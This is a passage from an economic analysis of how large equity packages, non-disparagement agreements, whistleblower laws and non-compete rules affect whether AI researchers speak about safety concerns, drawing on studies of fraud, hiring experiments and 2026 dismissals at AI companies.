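The hypothetical researcher with the $30 million package has $18 million to lose at the end of her first year. If she has a 5% chance of losing her job for speaking, her expected loss is $900,000 if no rival would hire her and zero if a rival would replace everything she forfeits. Before the bidding war, someone in the same job might have had $1.8 million in unvested shares, and a rival might have replaced half of that.

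| | Unvested equity (U) | Buy-out award (B) | Expected loss (L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bidding war, rivals welcome her | $1.8 million | $0.9 million | $45,000 |
| Before the bidding war, rivals avoid her | $1.8 million | 0 | $90,000 |
| During the bidding war, rivals welcome her | $18 million | $18 million | 0 |
| During the bidding war, rivals avoid her | $18 million | 0 | $900,000 |

The bidding war raises both U and B, so it can raise or lower the cost of speaking. In this example, it removes the cost for a researcher rivals would still hire and multiplies it by ten for one they wouldn't. A buy-out award of $25 million would even make dismissal profitable for the first researcher, giving her an expected gain of $350,000 from speaking.

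Whether rivals welcome her probably depends on what she says and to whom. If she complains to her manager, rivals may never hear of it. If she gives documents to a journalist, her next employer has to wonder whether she would leak its documents too. If she says that no company should build these systems, B is zero however many offers she gets, because accepting one would undermine what she said.

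The formula leaves out any fall in the value of the shares she keeps. It also gives every dollar equal weight, although someone with $20 million in the bank may not care much about losing another $18 million.

### Shares and silence in accounting fraud

The most direct evidence that shares can keep employees silent comes from companies that misreported their results. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked at how many stock options ordinary employees received at 663 companies whose shareholders sued them over misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

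Posner (2016), writing for the law firm Cooley, reports that the companies granted ordinary staff options over an average of 2.49% of their shares while they were misreporting, compared with 2.17% before the misreporting began and 1.67% after it became public. A control group granted 1.62%. Among the misreporting companies, the average grant was 1.37% where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44%, or 78% more, where no employee did.

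This finding is mainly about the share price, which the formula ignores. False accounts inflate the price, and it falls when they are exposed, so an employee with options loses money even if she keeps her job. In the fraud cases that Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied, shares dropped by about 20% on average in the two days around the first revelation. A drop of that size would cost a researcher with $20 million in shares $4 million.

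The evidence is weaker than the 78% suggests. Whistleblowers came forward at only about 10% of the companies (Morris, 2017, *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*), so one side of the comparison rests on roughly 70 companies. The sample also includes only companies that got caught, and nobody knows how many options companies granted when they misreported without getting caught. Call and colleagues described their evidence as circumstantial. A published response, *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, also described it that way and called parts of it puzzling.

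Other explanations are possible. A company that is short of cash has a reason both to pay in options and to falsify its accounts. Employees with generous options may also like their employer more and give it the benefit of the doubt.

It is hard to say whether shares would matter more or less at an AI company. A researcher with an ambiguous test result can persuade herself that nothing is wrong more easily than an accountant who finds a false invoice can. But an AI researcher can often warn of a danger without accusing anyone of a crime, and such a warning might not hurt the share price.

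### What happens to employees who speak

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) asked who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles for each case. By their standard, the whistleblower in the Enron case was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Sherron Watkins, the employee who usually gets the credit.

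Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, more than auditors (10%) or the securities regulator (7%). In 45% of these cases, the employee stayed anonymous. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many told reporters they would not do it again.

A larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, had similar findings. It tracked up to 1,168 people who had sued companies for defrauding the American government. More than a third said their employer had fired them, and only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. If p is one in three instead of one in twenty, the expected loss for the researcher whom rivals avoid is $6 million.

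That figure is too high for someone who raises a worry in a meeting. These employees had accused their employers in court, usually after their concerns were ignored. Employees whose managers fixed the problem would have had no reason to sue, so they would not be in the data.

Dey and colleagues found online career profiles for 89 whistleblowers, who took about a year on average to find a new job. For 52%, the new job was at least as good as the old one. Whistleblowers' incomes were still 7% to 9% lower up to ten years after the lawsuit, but nearly all of the loss fell on ordinary staff rather than middle and senior managers. If AI companies are similar, a well-known researcher risks much less by speaking out than the engineer who runs the tests.

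The income figures come from the neighbourhoods where whistleblowers lived, so they would not capture a fortune in forfeited shares.

#### Paying people to speak

Money can also encourage people to speak. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money the government recovers. Healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, so their employees are more likely to qualify. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they accounted for other differences between industries.

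Those who won rewards in their sample received $46.7 million on average, but these were very large frauds. Dey and colleagues put the expected reward at about $140,000. A later paper, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021), found that more people filed lawsuits after court decisions increased the financial incentive to come forward.

A share of fines would be hard to turn into a reward large enough to matter to a star researcher. California's AI safety law, SB 53, limits fines to $1 million per violation, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000 per violation. That is a third of what the researcher whom rivals avoid would expect to lose.

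#### Cushioning the loss of a job

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) come closest to testing the formula. They studied sharp increases in unemployment benefits, which make dismissal less costly, much as a buy-out award does. After these increases, employees sent the regulator more complaints about workplace safety. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so the extra complaints had substance. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet.

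This is stronger evidence than the study of stock options, because a company chooses how many options to grant, possibly for reasons connected with the fraud, but does not set its workers' unemployment benefits. It supports the idea that people are more willing to speak when they have a better alternative to their current job. The finding may not apply to people who are already rich, since unemployment benefits matter most to workers who could not pay their rent without them.

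### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also require employees to stay silent to keep money they have already earned. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise it. He refused, putting nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

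The formula leaves out vested equity because employees normally keep it for good. Under OpenAI's terms, however, Kokotajlo's expected loss was close to the full $2 million, because refusing to sign the agreement was enough to trigger the penalty, whether or not anyone caught or dismissed him. That is more than twice the expected loss of the hypothetical researcher whom rivals avoid, even though she has nine times as much at stake. Agreements like this can silence people while putting less money at risk than a large unvested grant does. They also work on former employees, who would otherwise be the freest to speak.

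Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied a related contract, the non-disclosure agreement, which forbids an employee to reveal information. After California, Illinois and New Jersey passed laws limiting companies' use of these agreements to conceal unlawful conduct such as harassment, employees in those states posted more critical reviews of their employers on Glassdoor, a website where staff can rate companies anonymously. The agreements had apparently deterred criticism even where the company would have struggled to identify the critic.

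In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

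### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic, two months before his first shares there would have vested. He had worked on the first stage of training models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that he was leaving the industry altogether, so he could not expect a rival to replace the shares. In the formula, p was 1 and B was 0, and he lost all of U, though he did not say how much that was.

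He still held OpenAI shares, so a warning about the industry could also cost him money. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026).

Coxon's case shows that forfeiting shares does not stop everyone from speaking. But he did not stay at Anthropic long enough to watch a grant multiply in value over several years. He also accused the company of very little. He told Mills that he had not seen it compromise safety to get ahead of competitors, but feared pressure to do so in the future.

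A day after Coxon's announcement, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. His reply is perhaps more surprising, because he presumably has a good deal of Anthropic stock and the company was preparing to go public.

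Hubinger's statement was about AI in general and an unsolved problem. Anthropic's own chief executive says similar things, so Hubinger probably faced little risk of being fired. A researcher who reports that her managers released a particular model despite a bad test result takes a quite different risk.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Three OpenAI researchers also criticised the industry freely that September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes their posts. Mikita Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10%. Jasmine Wang warned about the race to build AI that improves itself. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so.

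On 1 October, less than three weeks after Korbak's post, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three employees for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. That organisation was METR, a non-profit. OpenAI had let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, examine its internal records on the Hugging Face hack, with Korbak as their technical contact.

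The three researchers made their case on 8 October. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that each described a different reason for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
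| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work, and could not get the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their dealings with METR. In a statement quoted by ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also released an internal memo by an unnamed research leader, who strongly agreed with the researchers' safety recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not say which information they had mishandled. METR declined to comment.

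Korbak and Balesni both say their dealings with outside evaluators led to their dismissal, and OpenAI agrees that those dealings were part of the reason. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether OpenAI would have dismissed anyone else for the same thing. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if it had also dismissed uncritical employees for similar breaches, and the researchers' account would be more convincing if the company had let such employees off.

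Their former colleagues cannot tell who is right either. If OpenAI had named the exact breach, these colleagues could avoid it and keep talking to evaluators. Without that detail, anyone whose job involves outsiders has to assume a higher p. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three researchers wrote that the company's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged people from speaking freely. Employers have fair reasons not to publish the details of a disciplinary case, but the vagueness does harm even if OpenAI's account is entirely true.

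A disputed dismissal may also reduce B, since a rival that considers hiring one of the researchers has to decide whom to believe.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in January 2026. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about children's safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denied discriminating against anyone.

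### The people nobody hears from

The number of AI researchers who speak publicly depends on how many are worried as well as on how willing they are to say so. Money could therefore have discouraged researchers from speaking in 2026, even though many spoke up while their shares were soaring. Suppose that 100 researchers are worried one year and 10% of them speak publicly. The next year their shares are worth far more and only 3% of worried researchers speak, but after several alarming incidents 1,000 are worried. The number of speakers rises from 10 to 30, though each worried researcher has become much less likely to speak.

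People who speak also differ from people who stay silent. Dyck and colleagues note that whistleblowers weighed what they could lose and came forward anyway, so their experience tends to understate what others would lose by speaking. The cases above leave out any researcher who kept quiet because she had $18 million to lose.

Press reports also have the opposite bias. If a researcher raises a problem and her manager fixes it, there is no story, so the coverage overrepresents disputes and dismissals relative to ordinary complaints that worked.

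Private interviews and anonymous surveys can reach some of the people who have not spoken publicly. In March 2024, three months before the *Right to Warn* letter, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the American government. According to the report, workers at leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work, which suggests more worry than had appeared in public. To show that money kept people quiet, a survey would also have to ask how much unvested equity each person had and compare people in similar jobs.

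From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that AI employees make under SB 53. This will show how many people spoke to the authorities, but not how many considered it and decided against it. Large AI companies could see how many concerns go unreported by comparing anonymous staff surveys with the number of safety reports made through the anonymous internal channels that SB 53 requires them to run.

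### What the law protects

Legal protection could reduce what researchers risk by speaking, either by making dismissal less likely or by restoring some of what a dismissed employee loses. The three sets of rules that matter most to AI researchers are California's SB 53, a federal bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive, which the EU's AI Act extends to cover violations of the AI Act itself.

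| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law since September 2025 | Bill introduced in May 2025 | Law |
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, including former ones | Employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff |
| What they can report | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or weak security that could let someone steal advanced AI | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act |
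| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over them or the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people inside the company with authority over them or the problem | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Main gaps | Most researchers, contractors, and disclosures to the press or outside evaluators | Disclosures to the press or outside evaluators | Dangers that break no EU law |

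#### California

*California SB 53* (2025) sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that an AI model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few listed events, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A researcher who reports that they expect a model to injure 20 people is not reporting a catastrophic risk under this definition.

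The definition of a protected employee is narrow too. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Someone in Coxon's position, who trains models and has no formal responsibility for safety incidents, would probably not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects such people when they report that a company has broken the law, including SB 53.

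Korbak and Balesni might well have counted as employees under the new protections, but METR is not on the list of protected recipients. If OpenAI dismissed them for talking to METR, the protections would probably not apply, whoever is right about what they said.

SB 53's rules of proof are fairly favorable to employees who do qualify. The employee has to show only that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. It has a good chance of proving this if it can show a real breach of its information policy, and investigating a safety problem often means handling sensitive documents.

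#### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect far more people and cover smaller dangers. In June 2026 two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. These protections had not become law when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August. They note that the standard of a "substantial and specific" danger has protected government employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. They add that most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception.

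Under the bill, no contract can waive its protections, so an agreement like the one OpenAI offered Kokotajlo could not stop a researcher from going to Congress, though it could still stop her from speaking to the public. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to forbid employers from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. It also wants the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

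#### Europe

The EU directive already protects some public disclosures. A worker can go to the press if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent danger. She must be reporting a breach of EU law, but this can include safety failures, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The bigger limitation is that many of the researchers in the bidding war work in California, and it is uncertain how much the directive would help someone whose American employer dismisses her there.

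#### Whether protection works

Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the whistleblower protections in the 2002 Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the Enron scandal, led more employees to expose fraud. Their data ended in 2004, so the law had little time to take effect. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing made American workplaces safer, but only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them.

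Penalties that would deter most employers may be too small to deter an AI company. The federal bill provides for double back pay. If the hypothetical researcher wins her case after two years, double back pay on her salary comes to $2 million, but she has forfeited $18 million in shares and buy-out instalments. She could also claim compensatory damages, though the bill does not specify whether these include unvested equity.

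An order that keeps her in her job could be worth much more, because her shares would keep vesting during the case. SB 53 lets a court grant temporary relief once there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated, and requires the court to consider the effect on other employees who might want to speak. The federal bill has no such provision, and AIWI has asked Congress to add one.

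## Does high pay change who joins?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether large pay packages attract people to AI companies who care less about safety. The closest evidence comes from studies of biologists choosing between job offers and of people applying for health and community work in Uganda, Mexico and Zambia.

### What biologists gave up to publish

The economist Scott Stern studied whether scientists accept lower pay from employers that let them publish. Comparing salaries across jobs gives a misleading answer, because the most able scientists tend to get better pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong biologist can earn $90,000 at a secretive company or $80,000 at one that lets her publish, and a weaker one can earn $60,000 or $50,000. If the strong biologist chooses to publish and the weaker one takes the higher salary, the publishing job appears to pay $20,000 more, even though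 each of them would have to give up $10,000 to publish.

*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compares several job offers made to the same person, a method that *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015) explains. Stern surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral job, and his main sample covered 164 offers to 66 people. He recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publication, how strongly it encouraged it, and whether the recruit could continue her own research. Among offers to the same person, jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, even after Stern excluded universities. This difference did not appear when he compared offers across different people.

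The discount probably understates how much scientists value this freedom, because a company may also gain from letting its scientists publish and may share some of that gain with them in higher pay. If a biologist would give up $15,000 to publish, but the company passes on $5,000 of its own gain, her salary is only $10,000 lower. The method also assumes that the offers were equally serious and that the freer jobs did not differ in other important ways. Stern checked the first assumption by comparing accepted offers with rejected ones, which looked similar.

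Stern's biologists are more like AI researchers than the health workers in the field experiments are, and his result shows that highly trained people will accept lower pay for something else they want from a job. But scientists may give up salary to publish because it helps their careers, not because they want to protect the public. Williams notes that publications help a scientist get her next job. To learn how much pay researchers would give up for safety, someone would have to collect competing offers from AI companies and compare them as Stern did. Comparing average pay at Anthropic and Meta would not show this, because the two companies may hire people of different ability.

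### Three field experiments

Stern's method measures what people want, but not how the mix of applicants changes when an employer raises its pay. Economists have tested this by advertising the same job differently in different places.

#### Uganda

In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what women expected to earn in a new job as a health promoter with BRAC, a development organisation. One experiment, with 6,845 women, tested how expected pay affected their view of the job, and another, with 4,863, tested how it affected who applied. Higher expected earnings brought in 36% more applicants but discouraged women with strong social motives, who stayed longer and performed better when BRAC hired them.

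The women knew little about the job, so they took high pay as a sign that the work did less for the community. That was a reasonable guess, since the job combined health promotion with commercial activity.

#### Mexico

*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) found that higher pay did not attract applicants who were less motivated by public service. In 2011 the Mexican government was recruiting development agents for some of its poorest municipalities. It offered 5,000 pesos a month (about $500) at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at another 41. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and did better on a reasoning test. They also scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service.

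Applicants' past behavior was less encouraging. About 61% of those at the low-paid sites had done charity work in the past year, and the share was roughly ten percentage points lower at the better-paid sites. The statistical evidence for this difference is at least as strong as for the difference in the overall motivation score. But applicants at the better-paid sites were more likely to have a job, so they may have had less free time rather than weaker motives. There was no clear difference in volunteering.

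Dal Bó and colleagues explain the result with a model in which higher pay always raises the average ability of applicants. If ability and public spirit are unrelated in the population, the average applicant becomes less public-spirited as pay rises. If more able people tend to be more public-spirited, and the link is strong enough, the average applicant becomes more public-spirited too. Nobody knows whether the most able AI researchers care more about safety than the rest.

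#### Zambia

*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) measured what recruits achieved on the job. In 2010 Zambia was hiring community health workers in 48 districts, using posters about career opportunities in half of them and posters about serving the community in the other half. Neither poster mentioned pay, because the government had not yet set it, but the careers on offer paid much better than the starting job.

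The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants seemed somewhat less committed to their communities on average, although that difference could easily be chance. There was no gap among the strongest candidates, and local panels mostly chose from this group. If the panels had picked at random, recruits from the career districts would have scored 2.46 for social motivation, against 2.54 in the other districts, but the recruits they chose scored 2.55 in both.

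Over 18 months, the recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits. The share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower in the areas they served.

### Why the results differ, and what carries over to AI

| | Uganda | Mexico | Zambia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Expected earnings | Advertised salary | Emphasis on careers or on service |
| Applicants | More of them, but fewer with strong social motives | Abler, with mixed evidence on motives | Abler, and perhaps less socially motivated on average |
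| How the employer chose | BRAC recruited from the applicants | At random among those who passed a reasoning test | Panels chose mainly the most able |
| Evidence on later work | Socially motivated recruits performed better | None | Recruits drawn by careers performed better |

In Uganda, pay changed what people thought the job was for. This effect seems less likely at a well-known AI company, because candidates can read about its products, policies and disputes. The effect could matter more for a new company, or for a new safety team whose purpose outsiders find hard to judge.

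The Zambian result is the most reassuring, but the reason for it may not apply to AI. Ashraf and colleagues argue that very able people had better-paid alternatives, so they would apply only if they cared enough about the community to accept less money. Suppose an AI researcher could earn $3 million a year elsewhere. If a careful laboratory offers her $2 million, she joins only if working there is worth at least $1 million a year to her. If it offers $5 million, she may join without caring about safety at all. When a company pays more than its rivals, it can no longer assume that the most able applicants are also committed.

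In Zambia, a more capable health worker did more good even if her motives were mixed. But a more capable AI researcher who is indifferent to safety may make dangerous models arrive sooner. Much careful safety work is also harder to see than household visits, which are easy to count.

The sums are also hard to compare. The Mexican experiment raised pay by a third, from a wage already above the local median. These studies don't show how motives vary when an offer could make someone rich for life, but they do count against the claim that better rewards always bring in worse people.

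### Anthropic's attempt to screen for motive

In August 2026, Axios reported, based on one unnamed source, that Dario Amodei had questioned whether Anthropic's newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Later coverage stated the claim more strongly, including Landymore's (2026) *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, whose headline is a joke, not a quotation.

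Amodei is well placed to notice a change in his recruits, but his reported worry is not a measurement. Even if he is right, pay might not be the cause. Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies that month, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Salespeople might well care less about safety than the founding researchers did, whatever their pay.

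#### Pay without bargaining

Anthropic does not negotiate pay with candidates. In 2025 it also declined to match Meta's offers to individual employees. Amodei gave fairness as the reason, saying an employee should not earn many times more than an equally good colleague just because Meta had approached her.

This policy can reveal motives much as Stern's comparison does. An employee's decision to turn down a much larger offer is better evidence of her motives than anything she says. A company that matches every offer never learns who would have stayed anyway. But some employees may have stayed because they expected Anthropic's shares to be worth more than Meta's offer, in which case turning it down doesn't show commitment.

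#### The question about the shares

All Anthropic candidates have a "culture interview" with an employee. One applicant told Axios that the interviewer asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script. Anthropic has held culture interviews since it was founded, though two former employees said that the safety question was added later. Posts on Blind, a website where workers discuss employers anonymously, suggest that it was in use by 2025.

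The question describes a conflict Anthropic might face, but candidates can easily guess the right answer and have a lot to gain by giving it. Fore reports that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares, for some senior software engineers, and that some candidates were spending more than $4,000 on private coaching. The founder of one coaching company said a few thousand dollars is a sensible price for a salary that is $200,000 higher.

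In the earlier example, the laboratory has 200 applicants, of whom 60 are committed to safety and 140 are indifferent. Suppose an interview passes 90% of the committed applicants and 20% of the indifferent ones. Then 54 committed and 28 indifferent applicants pass, so the committed share rises from 30% of all applicants to 66% of those who pass. If the indifferent applicants then learn what to say and 80% of them pass, 112 of them get through. The committed share of those who pass falls to 33%, only slightly higher than it would be without the interview.

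Some evidence suggests that applicants exaggerate less than one might fear. In Mexico, applicants at the better-paid sites had more to gain by presenting themselves well, yet Dal Bó and colleagues found no sign that they had distorted their answers about social motives. But those applicants were competing for an extra 1,250 pesos a month and had signed an honour code. Nobody had told them whether the questionnaire would affect their chances, whereas a candidate at Anthropic knows that the interview counts.

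The question could even favour the wrong people. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had told the interviewer they would not be happy if the shares went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. If interviewers mark such candidates down, they reject people for telling an employer something unwelcome, which a safety culture needs people to do. A better interviewer would expect candidates to be unhappy about the loss and ask what they would do next.

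Anthropic also asks candidates about a moral dilemma they have faced and how they handled it. This is probably more useful, because an interviewer can press for details and a former colleague might be able to confirm the story. A candidate can rehearse this answer too, but she would find it harder to invent a job she had turned down or a project she had delayed to her own disadvantage.

The interview may also influence who applies. In Uganda, people took high pay as a sign that a job did little for the community. Awkward questions about money could likewise suggest that a job does a lot for the community and put off people who want only to get rich, though probably few of them when tens of millions of dollars are at stake.

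### New people or changed people

Suppose a survey found that Anthropic's staff in 2026 cared less about safety than its staff in 2022. The company might have hired different people, or the same people might have come to care less as their shares rose in value. Better interviews could help only if hiring was the cause.

Most of the evidence here is about who joins. The Zambian experiment was designed to isolate the effect of who joins on later work. Once hired, all the health workers trained together for a year and got the same information about careers, so differences in their later work should mainly reflect who had applied and been chosen. Amodei's reported concern is also about new recruits. Experiments on bankers' honesty, by contrast, test how a job affects people who already have it.

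The Zambian study offers one hint that recruits' priorities may change after they join. Ashraf and colleagues gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards that named possible benefits of the job. At the start of training, recruits from the career districts put 38% more weight on career opportunities than the others did. By the second survey, 22 months later, the difference was no longer significant. Those who had answered the community posters now gave careers 27% more weight than before, and service to the community 15% less.

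They may have learned that the job offered a career, without caring any less about their neighbours. But their answers at the start poorly predicted what they would say two years later, even though nobody had given them shares. An Anthropic recruit may truthfully say that she could accept losing her shares, but her answer could change once she owns them. To find out whether wealth changes her, the company would have to ask again after the shares have made her rich, preferably in an anonymous survey that cannot affect her pay.

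## What studies of non-compete agreements show

For decades, economists have studied how knowledge moves between employers, mostly in industries other than AI. Much of their best evidence comes from changes in non-compete laws.

A comparison of California with Massachusetts, like Gilson's, cannot separate the effect of the law from the effects of other differences between the two states. Researchers can estimate the law's effect better when one state changes its law and similar states do not. Suppose that a state starts enforcing non-competes, and the share of its engineers who change employers each year rises from 10% to 11%. If the share rose from 10% to 13% in similar states that kept their old law, the comparison suggests that enforcement lowered the share by two percentage points, even though it rose overall.

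This method assumes that the states would have followed the same trends if the law had not changed. That assumption fails if legislators changed the law because of what was already happening to jobs. Economists therefore look for changes that legislators made by accident, or that judges made while settling a single dispute.

### Michigan's accident

Michigan banned non-competes in 1905. In March 1985 it passed a general reform of competition law that repealed the statute containing the ban, apparently without intending to lift the ban. More than twenty pages of legislative analysis do not mention non-competes, and a local employment lawyer recalled that the change came "out of the blue".

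*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008) used patents to follow 98,468 inventors from Michigan and ten other states that did not enforce non-competes. It counted a move whenever an inventor's next patent belonged to a different employer. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes, its inventors outside the car industry became 19.8% less likely to move, relative to inventors in the other states. That figure comes from a draft, and *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) cites 15.4% for the version published in 2009. Mobility in Michigan levelled off in the 1980s but did not fall outright, while it kept rising elsewhere.

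The effect was larger for specialists. Inventors whose work was one standard deviation narrower than average were a further 12.4% less likely to move. A C++ programmer can take a job in an unrelated industry without breaking a non-compete, but most employers who want a speech-recognition scientist compete with her current employer. A researcher who trains frontier models is similarly specialized, so a non-compete would restrict her more than it would most engineers.

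Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015), in *Regional disadvantage?*, found that Michigan's enforcement of non-competes drove some inventors to states that did not enforce them. Those who collaborated widely and whose work had the most impact were the most likely to leave. Michigan employers also came to like the agreements less, according to another local lawyer, because the rule that stopped rivals from hiring their staff also stopped them from hiring their rivals' staff.

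### Hawaii's ban

In July 2015, Hawaii banned non-competes for employees of technology businesses only. It was the fourth state to restrict them, after California, North Dakota and Oklahoma, according to Fortune (2015). Legislators hoped to keep skilled workers on the islands and encourage them to start companies.

Hawaii's ban covered only the technology industry, so Balasubramanian and colleagues could compare the state's technology workers both with other workers in Hawaii and with technology workers elsewhere. Their preferred estimates combine the two comparisons.

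| Change after the ban | Whole period | First year | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers leaving their employer each quarter (9.1% before the ban) | +1.0 points | +1.1 points | +0.7 points |
| Monthly pay of new recruits | +4.2% | +5.5% | +1.7% |
| Monthly pay of all workers | +0.7% | +1.0% | About zero |

The ban applied only to new contracts, which helps explain why new recruits gained most. The smaller later figures could mean that the ban mainly released people who had been waiting to move. But the data end in early 2017, less than two years after the change, and include dismissals among departures. The law also banned clauses that stop former employees from soliciting, so the ban on non-competes may not account for the whole effect.

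Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared technology workers in 30 states between 1991 and 2008. Eight years after starting a job, workers in a state with average enforcement had held 8% fewer jobs and earned 4.6% less in total than similar workers in a state without enforcement. This evidence is weaker than the Hawaiian result because it relies on differences between states rather than a change within one, but it also suggests that non-competes hold down pay by limiting who can bid for workers. The bidding war for AI researchers is centred on California, where employers cannot use non-competes.

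### What happens to inventions

The largest study covers 73 changes in state law between 1991 and 2014. Judges made about 90% of these changes. In Virginia in 2002, for example, a court decided that a company could not bind an existing employee to a new non-compete merely by continuing to employ her.

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, scored each state's non-compete law every year on seven questions, such as how much the employer has to prove. Their main estimates compare states that changed their law, before and after the first change, with 11 states that never did. An average-sized change that made non-competes easier to enforce reduced patents by 16% to 18%, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. The effect grew over ten years.

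Johnson and colleagues checked whether companies had kept inventing and simply filed fewer patents. They looked at medicines and medical devices, where companies patent almost everything because competitors can easily take the products apart and copy them. Patents fell there too, though the evidence is weaker because there were fewer of them. Fields of technology that were concentrated in states with tighter laws also declined nationally, which suggests that inventors hadn't simply moved their work to other states.

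Slower movement of knowledge seems to explain much of the drop in patents. Tighter enforcement led inventors to change employers less often, and patents fell most in the fields where these moves fell most. The drop was twice as large for patents that built on another American company's work as for patents that did not.

The main estimates leave out California and Washington, where most of the American companies bidding for AI researchers are based. Patenting grew so fast in both states during the 1990s that no other state offered a fair comparison. Adding them back makes the estimated effect larger, if anything, but the result comes mostly from places unlike Silicon Valley.

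#### A test of secrecy

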